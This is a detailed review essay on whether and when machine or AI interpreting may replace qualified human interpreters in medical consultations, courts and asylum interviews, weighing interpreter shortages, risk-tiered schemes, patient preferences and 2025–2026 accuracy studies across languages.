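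Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015), in *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*, recorded 32 adult visits at a public hospital clinic in California in 2005. They divided the talk into 2,944 segments, each a stretch of speech by one person, and coded each as accurate or not. Two doctors rated how serious each error was. Visits had 27 errors on average, similar to what Flores and others (2003) found in pediatric visits, though the error rates for both kinds of interpreter were somewhat lower.

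| Measure | Professional | Ad hoc | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors with possible clinical consequences (Flores and colleagues) | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| Share of segments with an error (Nápoles and colleagues) | 25% in person, 23% by video | 54% | not studied |
| Share of errors rated moderately or highly significant (Nápoles and colleagues) | 3% in person, 7% by video | 8% | not studied |

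The rows measure different things. The 12 percent in the first row is the share of errors that could have mattered, about one in eight, and does not measure how much of the conversation went wrong. In the Californian clinic, the clearer finding is that ad hoc interpreters made twice as many errors, because the differences in seriousness were small enough to be due to chance. Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly four serious errors per 100 segments with an ad hoc interpreter, fewer than two by video and fewer than one in person.

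Both studies are small. Only five of the Californian visits had an ad hoc interpreter (four adult children and a nurse). The researchers couldn't assign patients at random because the clinic's staff thought it unethical to give anyone an untrained interpreter on purpose.

The ad hoc interpreters left something out in a third of all segments. In another 16 percent, they answered a question themselves instead of passing it on. Professionals did this in 1 percent. A daughter who knows her mother's history may answer for her to save time, but then the doctor never hears the mother's own account. A patient may also tell a machine things that they would not say in front of their child.

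Professional interpreters also vary widely. In the Massachusetts study, those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, against 33 for those with less, and only 2 percent of the better-trained group's errors could have had consequences. Years of experience made no significant difference. The professionals in California had taken a 40-hour course and passed an examination. These problems are not limited to Spanish. According to *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* (2025), studies of Spanish, Hmong and Japanese interpreting found that interpreters' most common errors were leaving things out and inserting their own version of what someone had said.

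The human alternative is therefore often poor, and a machine can improve on it without matching an excellent interpreter. To show that a given product is an improvement, researchers would have to count its errors the same way they count human errors.

### Was a human really unavailable?

The claim that no qualified interpreter is available is the weakest part of the argument. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a 56-year-old Spanish-speaking woman who came to a clinic to prepare for a planned hysterectomy. Her record showed that she needed an interpreter, but nobody had booked one. Spanish interpreters are not rare in the United States, and the clinic knew she was coming.

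Chen and colleagues' survey also suggests that organization and habit matter a great deal. About 70 percent of the doctors who answered said that too little time in the visit affected these patients' care at least sometimes, while about 30 percent said the same of limited access to telephone interpreters. In large medical groups, 68 percent of doctors regularly used professional interpreters, compared with 28 percent in private practice. The gap by length of career was wider, with 24 of 28 doctors in their first ten years of practice using them regularly, compared with 13 of 44 who had practiced for more than 30 years. Of the doctors surveyed, 78 percent also reported that some patients declined a professional interpreter or preferred a relative.

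In the courts, the shortage is partly a matter of pay. A job notice from the Circuit Court of Cook County offers a Spanish interpreter $65,357 to start and $70,137 after certification. Austin lists low pay among the reasons the county struggles to recruit and keep interpreters, along with stressful conditions and the psychological toll. Solinsky Duryea (2026), in *S.F. court interpreters set to walk out today over ‘unfair labor practices’*, reports that San Francisco interpreters planned a half-day walkout on October 16, 2026, and complain that they earn far less than their federal counterparts. A county that can't fill posts at the salary it offers has a shortage, but it could raise the salary.

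A person with no interpreter in the room may also be able to reach one by phone or video. *New Court Access Initiatives for Non-English Speaking Persons*, an undated notice from the Cook County court, announces a telephone interpreting service with a projected wait of 15 seconds. In the Californian clinic, the same interpreters had almost identical error rates in person and by video. NCIHC (2025), the US health care interpreting council, is wary of AI-only services but accepts that video interpreting can be about as accurate as interpreting in the room. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that put interpreter phones at patients' bedsides. The share of patients with limited English who gave adequately informed consent to a procedure rose from 29 to 54 percent, though it stayed below the level for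 English speakers.

Remote interpreting has its own drawbacks. In one outpatient study that Kwan and colleagues cite, doctors spent 36 minutes on a visit with a telephone interpreter and 27 with one in the room. The San Francisco interpreters' union wants limits on remote work in court. But a hospital that has a telephone interpreting service and doesn't use it can't fairly describe its choice as one between a machine and no interpreter.

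That leaves some cases in which an interpreter is truly unavailable, such as the first minutes of an emergency, a failed connection, or a language with very few interpreters. The last case supports the argument less than it seems to, because languages with few interpreters are often low-resource languages too, and machines are likely to perform worst in those. Machines perform best in languages such as Spanish, for which a human interpreter is usually easier to reach. The argument therefore works best for urgent conversations in widely spoken languages, which is close to what St James's asked for.

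There is a good answer to all this. The woman in the clinic didn't cause the booking error, and it would make no sense to refuse her a useful tool because someone else should have planned better. Li and colleagues found no clear rise in interpreter use across studies from 1997 to 2025, so patients who wait for hospitals to improve may wait a long time. (Only five of the 32 studies they reviewed date from the 2020s, which makes it hard to tell whether video has begun to help.)

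Both points can be right because doctors and managers face different choices. A doctor who has tried and failed to get an interpreter by telephone has to choose between a machine and nothing. The hospital's managers decide whether there is a telephone interpreting contract, whether the booking system flags patients who need an interpreter, and how long appointments last. If those decisions leave a patient without an interpreter, the managers can't use that as evidence that software is the only option.

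### When a wrong answer is worse than none

A doctor who knows that they haven't understood can repeat the question, order a test, keep the patient overnight or look for help, but one who hears a clear sentence in good English will probably act on it, even if the translation is wrong. In an example from Nápoles and colleagues, a doctor said that the patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the human interpreter said every four, which could add up to six grams of acetaminophen a day. The patient had no reason to check with a pharmacist, as someone who had understood nothing might have done.

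The trade-off can be written down. Let $p$ be the chance that a rendering is right, $G$ the benefit of acting on a right one instead of leaving the gap, and $L$ the harm of acting on a wrong one instead of leaving the gap. The machine is better than nothing when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a wrong rendering does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the machine has to be right more than 90 percent of the time to be better than no interpreter. When a patient may be having a heart attack, leaving a question unanswered is dangerous, so a right rendering does a lot of good and a less accurate machine can still help. The machine has to be much more accurate if the conversation is about an operation that could wait until an interpreter is free, because a right rendering then does less good. Anything that helps people notice a mistake before they act reduces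 the harm a wrong rendering does.

This objection assumes that people without an interpreter allow for what they haven't understood, and in medicine they often don't. In the Massachusetts study, visits without an interpreter produced errors, and a fifth of those errors could have had consequences. Of the 91 doctors in Chen and colleagues' survey who spoke to patients in another language, 22 rated their own command of it as fair or poor. Some doctors do respond with caution. One study in Kwan and colleagues' review found that patients without an interpreter had more expensive tests and 2.6 times the odds of admission to hospital. That may be safer than acting on a false history, but it is costly and unpleasant for the patient.

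The lack of an interpreter is harder to ignore in court. A member of New York's court system told amNewYork that it is very difficult to proceed when someone can't follow or answer questions in English. The usual result is a postponement. A machine that allowed a short scheduling hearing to go ahead could help a jailed defendant considerably. At trial, however, misinterpreted testimony could do far more harm than another week's wait. Asylum applicants face a similar choice, because a postponed interview can still take place later, while a badly interpreted one leaves a written account that the applicant may never have given.

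## The view that permission should depend on the risk of the conversation

On this view, who interprets should depend on how much harm an error could do. If a machine swaps left for right when a patient asks the way to radiology, the patient walks down the wrong corridor, but after the same error in a conversation about surgery, the patient may agree to an operation on the wrong knee. A machine can therefore handle directions or meal choices, while a qualified interpreter handles consent, a diagnosis, testimony or an account of persecution.

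The shortage of interpreters is a good reason to sort conversations by risk. Contra Costa Health, a county health system in California, has 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities, according to *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026). An interpreter who is explaining appointment times isn't available to a patient who is deciding about surgery. Moving simple work to software can free a lot of time. Interpreters at Children's Hospital Los Angeles used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for one discharge, and now spend 5 to 10 minutes correcting a machine's draft. That is written translation, where a person can check every page, but the hospital can use the time saved for spoken interpreting.

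An NHS England framework for interpreting services, published in May 2025, describes plans at Nottingham University Hospitals to prioritise face-to-face interpreting for higher-risk conversations and telephone interpreting for routine ones. Staff at a hospital that Valdez, van Heeswijk and Warren surveyed made a similar distinction with translation tools, although they had no policy to follow. They used the tools mostly in routine care and thought them inappropriate for complex conversations. *Translation in the NHS* (do Carmo and Herbert, 2025) found that most use of machine translation in the English health service had no formal policy, risk assessment or training behind it. Staff with translation apps on their phones would probably ignore a total ban, and might take a rule more seriously if it allowed harmless uses.

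### Published schemes

The SAFE-AI Task Force's *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024) sets out steps for choosing between AI and a human interpreter. Staff first ask whether the encounter is low-risk, and call a human interpreter if it isn't. In a low-risk encounter, they can use AI if the content is simple. If the content is complex, they use AI with human oversight if the software can handle it, and a human interpreter if it can't. Eleven people from the interpreting industry founded the task force in 2023, and its ethical principles include accountability to the people who depend on the interpreting.

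Other schemes list kinds of conversation. Haynes offers a hypothetical framework for policymakers, and *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for clinicians.

| Scheme | Machine alone or with basic checks | Machine with human review or verification | Human interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes | Scheduling, directions, nonurgent portal messages, public education | Routine follow-up visits, preparation for a colonoscopy, discharge instructions for complex conditions | Consent, end-of-life talks, mental health visits, a new cancer diagnosis, strokes, heart attacks and sepsis |
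| Kokorelias and colleagues | Scheduling, administrative notices, general information | Routine discharge instructions, standard education materials | Consent, complex diagnoses, mental health, end-of-life and other emotionally sensitive talks |

The two frameworks agree about scheduling and consent but differ on what belongs in the middle risk category. Haynes includes live conversation if the clinician can easily reach a human interpreter. Kokorelias and colleagues include only written material, because most of the evidence is about written text. They also want staff to record the tool and language used, and to ask patients to repeat the instructions in their own words (teach-back).

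Opalite Health, which sells AI medical interpreting, also uses three risk levels, but its customers already use the product for clinical discussions. Haynes reports that the company's system flags medium- and high-risk content for human review and lets staff correct translations as they happen. Two hospitals could therefore both say they treat consent as high-risk, even if one calls an interpreter and the other has someone monitor the machine.

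Risk depends on how likely an error is as well as how much harm it would do, and the likelihood depends heavily on the language. Staff following the SAFE-AI steps don't ask whether the software is capable unless the content is complex. A simple conversation in Khmu, one of the rare languages that Contra Costa needs, would go to the machine before anyone had asked whether the machine works in Khmu. Officials at California's health agency give the example of a model that is 95 percent accurate on Spanish discharge summaries but less than 80 percent accurate on mental health material in Hmong or Tagalog. A scheme should set limits for each language as well as for each kind of conversation.

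In August 2025 the SAFE AI Task Force (2025) released the first part of a toolkit for organizations that are considering AI interpreting. It includes checklists for scoring each use by risk, deciding when to bring in a human interpreter, and requiring vendors to run a pilot and provide human backup. According to Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, the risk scale has five points, from "no risk" to "high risk," but each organization decides what counts as low or high.

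That flexibility is useful because a dental clinic and a trauma unit face different dangers, but it also lets the organization that pays for interpreting decide which conversations count as routine. Haynes puts telephone interpreting at about $2 to $5 a minute, roughly 60 to 150 times what OpenAI charges developers for its translation model. A finished medical product would cost more than the model, but a manager short of money would still have a strong reason to call a conversation routine.

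Courts have less detailed schemes. NCSC says US courts may be able to use machine translation for limited interactions outside court proceedings, and for drafts that professional translators then review. *Why Courts Are Warning Against Using Google Translate for Legal Matters* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the same guide rules out machine translation for telling people their legal rights. CEPEJ asks European courts to use AI in a "risk-sensitive" way under human oversight, but sets no risk levels. It urges particular care over how interpreting is done when a court is judging credibility. By that standard, very little of an asylum interview would be low-risk, because the official may compare any answer, even one about a bus journey, with the rest of the applicant's account.

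### When waiting is also dangerous

Haynes reserves strokes, heart attacks and sepsis for human interpreters because a mistake could be devastating. But these patients also have the least time to wait for one. Contra Costa's policy requires human involvement in all direct communication with patients but, unlike Haynes, relaxes its rule in emergencies. Clinicians then have limited discretion, for example to explain treatment when they can't get an interpreter.

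The trade-off is the same as when no interpreter is available. The share of renderings the machine gets right has to exceed $L/(G+L)$, where $L$ is the harm of a wrong rendering and $G$ the benefit of a right one. Suppose a wrong rendering would do the same harm in a talk about elective surgery as during a heart attack. The surgery can wait, so a right rendering brings less benefit there. If the harm is 50 times that benefit, the machine has to be right more than 98 percent of the time. If harm and benefit are equal during the heart attack, the threshold falls to 50 percent. These figures are invented, and a hospital would struggle to estimate real ones. Sorting by harm alone puts both conversations in the same group, although using the machine is much easier to justify during the heart attack.

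A scheme can allow for this by also making permission depend on how long an interpreter would take to arrive. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* accepts Google Translate for children's emergency visits if the problem is not critical and no interpreter is available. This compromise is cautious, but it leaves out the critical cases in which even a few minutes' delay could be serious.

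### What patients prefer

Patients who compared AI and human interpreters drew a similar line to the one in the schemes. Gezzer Ortega of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston led the study, "Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care," which NEJM Catalyst published in 2026. According to Mass General Brigham (2026), 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients watched standardized, simulated postoperative consultations with both an AI interpreter and a human interpreter on video. They also gave interviews and completed surveys, including one on their digital health literacy.

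No Barrier supplied the AI interpreter and Jeenie supplied the human one (Abramovitch, 2026, *AI Medical Interpreter Findings in the NEJM Catalyst Study*). Abramovitch is a co-founder of No Barrier. Both companies have promoted the results. Jeenie's *At Mass General Brigham, Researchers Tested AI and Remote Video Interpretation* (2026) gives more space to the patients' reasons for preferring a person.

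The patients liked the AI for its speed, convenience and privacy in routine or time-sensitive situations. For emotional, complex or high-stakes conversations, they preferred the human interpreter, whom they associated with empathy and cultural understanding. Some worried that the AI would not know words from their own country. Abramovitch says that No Barrier's product supports the Spanish of Mexico, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Puerto Rico and the United States, a list that leaves out Colombia and most of Central America. Patients also had complaints about video interpreting, including technical delays and doubts that the interpreter conveyed the message faithfully.

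This is useful evidence about what patients want, but it can't show which interpreter was more accurate. The group was small and spoke a language for which software has plenty of training data. The patients also watched other people's conversations and might have felt differently if the machine had translated news about their own operation.

An earlier survey, from late 2023, found the same general pattern but a different attitude to urgency. The SAFE-AI Task Force (2024) reports answers from 243 users of interpreting services, of whom 54 percent thought automated interpreting suitable for low-risk conversations and 16 percent for high-risk ones. The surgical patients had valued AI when time was short, but only 26 percent of these users thought it suitable for urgent conversations, compared with 40 percent for nonurgent ones. Only 11 percent of all the survey's respondents had used or tested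 automated interpreting more than a little.

Risk-based schemes can also conflict with patients' wish for privacy. One patient in Ortega's study said, "With AI I feel like no one else is listening." People often care most about privacy when the subject is sensitive, which is when these schemes require a human interpreter. In a small language community, that interpreter may know the patient's family. Paone (2026), in *Study examines perceptions of AI and RVI language interpretation tools*, reports that patient agency was a dominant theme across the interviews, so a scheme that assigns the interpreter by topic alone would deny these patients much of what they wanted.

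### A routine blood-pressure check

Suppose a nurse is checking a Spanish-speaking patient's blood pressure with a machine interpreting, and asks whether she takes her tablets every day. The patient answers, *Sí, menos el domingo, que me apretaba el pecho* ("Yes, except Sunday, when my chest felt tight"). Her answer about tablets also describes a possible heart problem, so in Haynes's framework she has moved from the middle group to the top one within a sentence. The middle group's sample questions include "Any new issues?", which invites patients to raise problems like this.

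The patient might instead say *menos el domingo, que mi marido me levantó la mano*. This usually means that her husband hit her or threatened to. It can also literally mean that he lifted her hand, which might sound harmless to a nurse holding her arm to fit the cuff.

The nurse will call an interpreter only if she realizes the subject has changed, and she depends largely on the machine to find out. If it omits the words about the chest or takes the husband's gesture literally, she may note a missed dose and carry on. The machine may also be less accurate at that moment. The SAFE-AI Task Force's list of difficult situations for AI includes victims of crime or abuse, stroke patients and people who only half express a thought.

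The SAFE-AI steps start with a single assessment, which would have rated this encounter low-risk. Kokorelias and colleagues add that staff should stop and defer to an interpreter if they are unsure whether the patient has understood. This rule helps when the output is garbled or the patient looks puzzled, but "Yes, except Sunday" gives the nurse no reason to be unsure.

A scheme therefore has to classify a conversation by what the patient might say in it, as well as by the purpose of the appointment. "Where is radiology?" rarely leads to another subject, but a patient might say anything in reply to "How are you feeling?", so the nurse should be able to reach an interpreter before she asks it. Some apps limit staff to preset phrases, and Panayiotou et al. (2019) thought these might suit everyday conversation, but the patient may still want to say something else. Even a conversation about meal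 choices becomes risky if the patient mentions that nuts make her throat swell.

Appointment messages can contain medical instructions too. NHS England describes a Romanian-speaking family who received letters in English about their child's scan. They understood the date, time and place but not that the child had to fast, and the hospital canceled the scan twice.

The nurse also needs reasons to switch that don't depend entirely on the translation, such as tears, a lowered voice or a hand on the chest. Software could search the Spanish transcript for words like *pecho* before translating it. This would catch a clause that the translation later dropped, but it wouldn't help if the recognizer had misheard the word or the system kept no transcript.

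The nurse's next step depends on what the patient has said. If the patient reports chest pain, the nurse should start the medical checks and keep using the machine for short questions, such as whether it hurts now, while a colleague gets an interpreter on the line. An interpreter in the SAFE-AI survey suggested the same arrangement for emergencies in general. If the patient reports violence and is not in immediate danger, waiting a few minutes is usually safer than having a phone read out a question that her husband might overhear. The nurse should make sure the patient is alone and ask whether she would be comfortable with a human interpreter. In either case, the interpreter should go back over the patient's earlier answers, because the nurse's notes of them are based on the machine's interpretation.

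### Where the three views part

Supporters of the three views could accept the same error rate for a product and still disagree about using it, partly because they compare it with different things. Those who want only qualified interpreters compare it with a trained professional, while those who would use it when no interpreter is available compare it with relying on a relative, using gestures or waiting. Those who would decide by risk choose the comparison according to the risk of the conversation. Singh and colleagues compared LingualAI with certified interpreters and found that it conveyed meaning about as well, within a margin they had set in advance. A product could fail that test and still interpret better than an untrained relative.

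They also disagree about whether anyone will notice an error. People who oppose machine interpreting think catching mistakes takes someone who knows both languages. The case for using a machine when the alternative is no interpreting at all is stronger if doctors and patients can spot a bad translation and ask again. Sorting conversations by risk relies even more on people noticing problems, because a nurse who doesn't notice that a conversation has become risky won't call the interpreter the scheme requires.

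A later check can correct only some errors. A lost patient can ask for directions again, and a nurse can take a medical history again at the next visit, but an interpreter who finds a mistake in a consent discussion after the operation has found it too late. In court or an asylum interview, someone can use a recording to correct the translation, but by then the lawyer or official may have based the rest of their questions on the wrong answer. Whether an error can be corrected in time may be a better guide to risk than the subject of the conversation. People would still disagree about how much to rely on checks that busy institutions may never carry out.

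The last disagreement is about who is responsible when a machine's errors cause harm. Supporters of human-only interpreting want an identifiable person who has accepted a professional duty. Someone who uses a machine because there is no alternative may hold the institution responsible for the lack of an interpreter. Kokorelias and colleagues say that responsibility for translation errors remains unclear and could involve clinicians, health care organizations, developers or regulators. If permission depends on risk, the managers who classified a blood-pressure check as routine could also be responsible, and a nurse who followed their rule could reasonably say that the managers made the decision.

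## How accurate machines are in medical consultations

Each of the three views depends on an estimate of how often machines make medically important errors. The results of studies published in 2026 seem to differ widely. In one study, Google Translate made a clinically significant error in a third of the passages it interpreted. In another, an app conveyed meaning about as well as certified interpreters did. The researchers tested different software in different languages. They also measured accuracy in different ways, which accounts for much of the gap.

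### How researchers measure accuracy

The most direct way to measure accuracy is to count errors. Someone who knows both languages compares each rendering with the original, and a clinician decides which errors could affect care. Researchers who don't know the language can use back-translation, in which a second translator puts the rendering back into the original language, and compare the result with the original. This makes it practical to test six languages at once. However, the second translator may add mistakes, or hide one by guessing what a garbled sentence meant.

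In many studies, bilingual people instead rate each rendering, usually from 1 to 5, for qualities such as meaning and fluency, and the researchers average the ratings. Averages are useful for comparing two interpreters overall, but they can hide rare, serious mistakes. A few researchers test comprehension by asking the listener questions about what the speaker said. Automatic scores are the cheapest but, like word error rate, are a poor measure of safety.

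### Google Translate against trained interpreters

In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (2026), Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues used 14 passages from recordings of doctors in real outpatient visits. The passages averaged 78.5 words and kept the doctors' fillers and loose grammar. In early 2026 a researcher read each passage into the Google Translate app on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Trained interpreters interpreted the same passages from the original recordings, so each method produced 84 renderings.

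Professional translators who had not seen the original English then translated every rendering back into English. Two researchers marked where these translations differed from the original. A clinician with 25 years of experience judged which differences mattered, without knowing the language or whether the rendering came from a person or the app.

| Language | Google Translate: clinically significant errors | Interpreters: clinically significant errors |
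|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

The app got 4 of 28 passages (14.3 percent) wrong in Spanish and Vietnamese and 24 of 56 (42.9 percent) wrong in the other four languages. In one clinically significant error, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning." The clinician accepted smaller changes, such as "swelling" for "cyst."

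The test was easier for the app than a real consultation in one way, because a single researcher read everything aloud instead of the doctors. It was also harder in some ways, since few people would talk to a phone for 80 words without stopping, and a doctor who saw nonsense on the screen could repeat the sentence. The interpreters were at a disadvantage too, because they couldn't ask a recording for clarification.

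The human interpreters had finished a four-week course in 2024 or 2025 and worked locally, but none held national certification, so they were not the most qualified available. There seems to have been one interpreter per language, so the human results may reflect only six people. Three of the four human errors were in Amharic, where the interpreter did hardly better than the app. Feinberg and colleagues can't tell whether the interpreter, the back-translation or the reviewers caused this.

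The marking is a more serious weakness. The two researchers checked their agreement on 20 renderings, then one marked all the app's output and the other marked all the interpreters'. The clinician saw only the renderings they had flagged, so if the person marking the app was stricter, its error count would have been too high. The categories are also hard to follow. In Burmese, the researchers marked four of the app's renderings as linguistically wrong, but the clinician found eight clinically wrong. The first figure presumably leaves out renderings marked "partially wrong," a label meant for errors that don't change the clinical meaning. If so, the clinician overruled the researchers at least four times in Burmese and at least twice in Swahili.

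The statistics in the article's abstract don't match those in its body. For clinically significant errors, the abstract has a test statistic of 45.07 and the body 24.00. Both come from McNemar's test, which compares two methods on the same items and uses only the items on which they disagree:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of passages that only the app got wrong and $c$ the number that only the interpreter got wrong. With 28 errors against 4, $b-c$ is 24 and the statistic can't be larger than 24, so the figure in the abstract is impossible. It also appears in the researchers' preprint, *There's not an APP for That* (2026), and they probably forgot to update it. The same thing happened with linguistic errors, where the abstract gives 19.78 and the body 7.12.

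The statistic reaches 24 only if $c$ is zero, so the corrected value shows that the interpreters made no clinically significant error on any passage that the app got right.

Weaknesses in the marking probably can't fully explain a gap of 28 to 4. The figures for single languages are much less certain. Two errors in 14 Spanish passages would be consistent with a true error rate from about 2 to 43 percent. The 84 renderings also provide less information than 84 separate passages would, because one difficult passage could cause an error in all six languages.

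A machine is better than no interpreter when $p > L/(G+L)$, where $p$ is the probability that a rendering is right, $G$ is the benefit of a right one and $L$ is the harm of a wrong one. In Spanish and Vietnamese, the app got 24 passages right and 4 wrong, so using it makes sense if a wrong rendering does less than six times as much harm as a right one does good. In the other four languages, it got 32 right and 24 wrong, so the harm would have to be less than 1.3 times the benefit.

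### LingualAI against certified interpreters

Singh and colleagues tested their own university's app, LingualAI, in English and Spanish. They wrote three scenarios for an ear, nose and throat clinic, with 18 lines for the clinician and 15 for the patient. Two pairs of native speakers recorded the lines, and the app and two certified interpreters interpreted them. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the results from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities, without being told which came from the app.

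Singh and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to check whether the app was worse than the interpreters by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 0.30 points, partly based on the usual spread of such ratings and partly because bilingual clinicians thought a shift of that size would begin to affect their confidence. The app would pass if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between its average rating and the interpreters' was below 0.30.

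| Quality | Interpreters' average | LingualAI's average | Difference | Upper end of interval | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 4.81 | 4.75 | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 4.82 | 4.70 | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 4.87 | 4.73 | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Clarity | 4.88 | 4.36 | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |
| Clinical confidence | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |

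The app passed on these three qualities and failed on the other nine. (The differences come from a separate calculation, so a few don't exactly match the averages.) With a stricter margin of 0.20, applied to the first two scenarios, the app passed only on terminology.

Clarity and fluency matter because a patient has to understand the voice to benefit from an accurate translation. The raters may have recognized the synthetic voice and marked it down. Singh and colleagues argue that this makes the results for meaning conservative. That is plausible, but the raters' dislike of the delivery may have had very little effect on their marks for meaning.

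A bigger problem is that almost all the ratings were near the top of the scale. The median was 5 for every quality, so the ratings could barely show which interpreter was better. A high average can also hide dangerous mistakes. If an interpreter reversed the meaning of one line in 20, scoring 1 on that line and 5 on the rest, their average would fall by only 0.20 points, which is less than the margin. Passing the test for meaning therefore doesn't show that LingualAI rarely makes dangerous mistakes, and the published results include no count of clinically significant errors.

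The raters didn't agree much either. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.31 overall and 0.37 for meaning. These scores are low partly because nearly every mark was a 5, the maximum. Raters would often agree by chance, so the few lower marks largely determined the scores. Eight clinicians rated the first scenario, seven the second and only four the third, because the work was long and tiring.

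This is still reasonable evidence that an app built for clinics can translate short, scripted Spanish and English well. Native speakers spoke standardized lines, with no emotion, interruptions or background noise.

### Earphones and smart glasses

*Wearable Real-Time Translation in Rhinology* (Anisman, Pudik and colleagues, 2026) tested the live translation built into Apple's AirPods and Meta's AI glasses. Medical translators played both doctor and patient in three scripted visits about nosebleeds and sinus disease, one of which included consent for surgery. Medical interpreters scored every sentence and rated how serious any error was likely to be.

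In Spanish, the AirPods made 2 clinically significant errors in 116 sentences (1.7 percent) and the Meta glasses made 7 (6 percent). In Mandarin, which the glasses did not support, the AirPods made 9 in 91 sentences (9.9 percent), an average of three per visit over three visits of about six minutes each. Yet the Mandarin sentences averaged 4.59 on a five-point scale for seriousness, where 5 is best, so a buyer who saw only that average would probably think the product was safe.

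The devices generally did worse with ordinary words than with technical vocabulary. They turned "liver disease" into "liberty disease" and, in Mandarin, "blowing your nose" into "blowing with wind." In one severe error, a device missed the word "not" and reversed an instruction. The devices correctly translated the drug name Eliquis and the phrase "chronic rhinosinusitis," but had trouble with the blood-pressure drug labetalol.

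Visits using the AirPods were shorter than those with an in-person interpreter, by 32 percent in Spanish and 20 percent in Mandarin, which is an advantage in a busy clinic. But Anisman and colleagues only timed the interpreters' visits and did not score them for accuracy, so the study can't show how much accuracy a clinic would lose by using the AirPods instead.

### Real consultations, translated afterward

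The other 2026 study of natural speech, *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* by Chao, Huang and colleagues, used recordings of 20 cardiology and lung clinic visits in Taiwan. The team transcribed them word for word and used ChatGPT, Google Translate and UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app, to translate all 2,450 utterances from Chinese into Japanese. Eight medical interpreters rated a selection of the translations for accuracy from 0 to 5. The median rating was 5 for ChatGPT and 2 for each of the other two tools.

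The errors show how unscripted speech affects machine translation. A family member began to say "index," broke off, and started again with "kidney index," meaning a measure of kidney function. The first syllable of the Chinese word for "index" can also mean "finger." In Google Translate's Japanese version, the patient's finger and the index finger of his kidney were in a very bad state. ChatGPT correctly wrote that his kidney function was poor.

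This study tested translation more than interpreting. The researchers typed the transcripts into ChatGPT and Google Translate, so neither had to recognize speech. They also told ChatGPT who was speaking and which kind of clinic it was. Only UD Talk worked from sound, and a research assistant read the transcripts aloud to it. UD Talk's translation function is based mainly on Google's, and its output was identical to Google Translate's for 87 percent of the utterances, so speech recognition seems to have added few errors when the transcripts were read carefully. It might have added many more if the speaker had been a breathless patient.

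The interpreters rated 40 utterances, less than 2 percent of the total. An investigator who had seen the translations chose them and left out any that all three systems had translated identically. That makes differences between the systems easier to see, but a median of 2 therefore doesn't describe Google Translate's performance on a whole consultation. There was no human interpreter for comparison. In the article's main table, UD Talk has the top satisfaction scores from Japanese readers, while in the text ChatGPT has them. The text fits the other results better, so the table's columns are probably in the wrong order.

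The interpreters liked how ChatGPT clarified implied meanings and rebuilt broken sentences. This usually helps the listener, but a doctor checking for confusion after a stroke needs to know that the patient's sentences were broken.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference between these studies comes from what they counted. Feinberg and colleagues counted a whole passage as wrong if it contained one clinically significant error, while Anisman and colleagues counted single sentences. A passage of 80 words might contain about five sentences. If each sentence has a 3 percent chance of a serious error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a passage is

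$$1 - 0.97^5 \approx 0.14$$

which is the rate Feinberg and colleagues found for Spanish and Vietnamese. The AirPods' 1.7 percent per sentence in Spanish is therefore much closer to that result than it looks, and with so few errors the remaining difference could be chance. The same conversion puts Google Translate's rate in the four less common languages at about 11 percent per sentence, similar to the AirPods in Mandarin.

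Scores also depend on how difficult the material is. The World Health Organization's test of the product Wordly, the source of the "one pass in 90" result, used speeches chosen for features such as accents, figures and speed. According to *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025), testers gave each segment 1 point if it was good, half a point if poor and nothing if unacceptable, and the pass mark was 75 percent. Slides from CIOL (2026), a British association for linguists, give the average as 46 percent. The result is a poor guide to consultations, but it shows how far scores can drop when testers look for hard material instead of writing clean test cases.

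Accuracy also depends on the system, as the gap between the AirPods and the Meta glasses shows. None of these studies covers the newest models of late 2026. Chao and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, and Feinberg and colleagues made their recordings early in 2026. Error rates may well be lower now, but a hospital would need a new test to know by how much.

### Differences between languages

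The most consistent finding is probably that machines are more accurate in common languages than in less common ones. Much of the evidence comes from written discharge instructions, which don't require the software to recognize speech. Briva-Iglesias reviews a 2025 study by Martos and others in which AI translations of such instructions came close enough to professional ones in Spanish, though only for completeness and the seriousness of errors, but fell short in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Another study, by Brewster and others, found wide variation across six languages.

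How widely a language is used does not reliably predict how accurately machines translate it. Kokorelias and colleagues describe a test of written discharge instructions in which more than 90 percent of sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, which has plenty of training data, accuracy was about 89 percent for GPT-4 and 80 percent for Google Translate, and up to 6 percent of the sets of instructions had potentially harmful errors. They suspect that Russian's complexity caused the poorer results.

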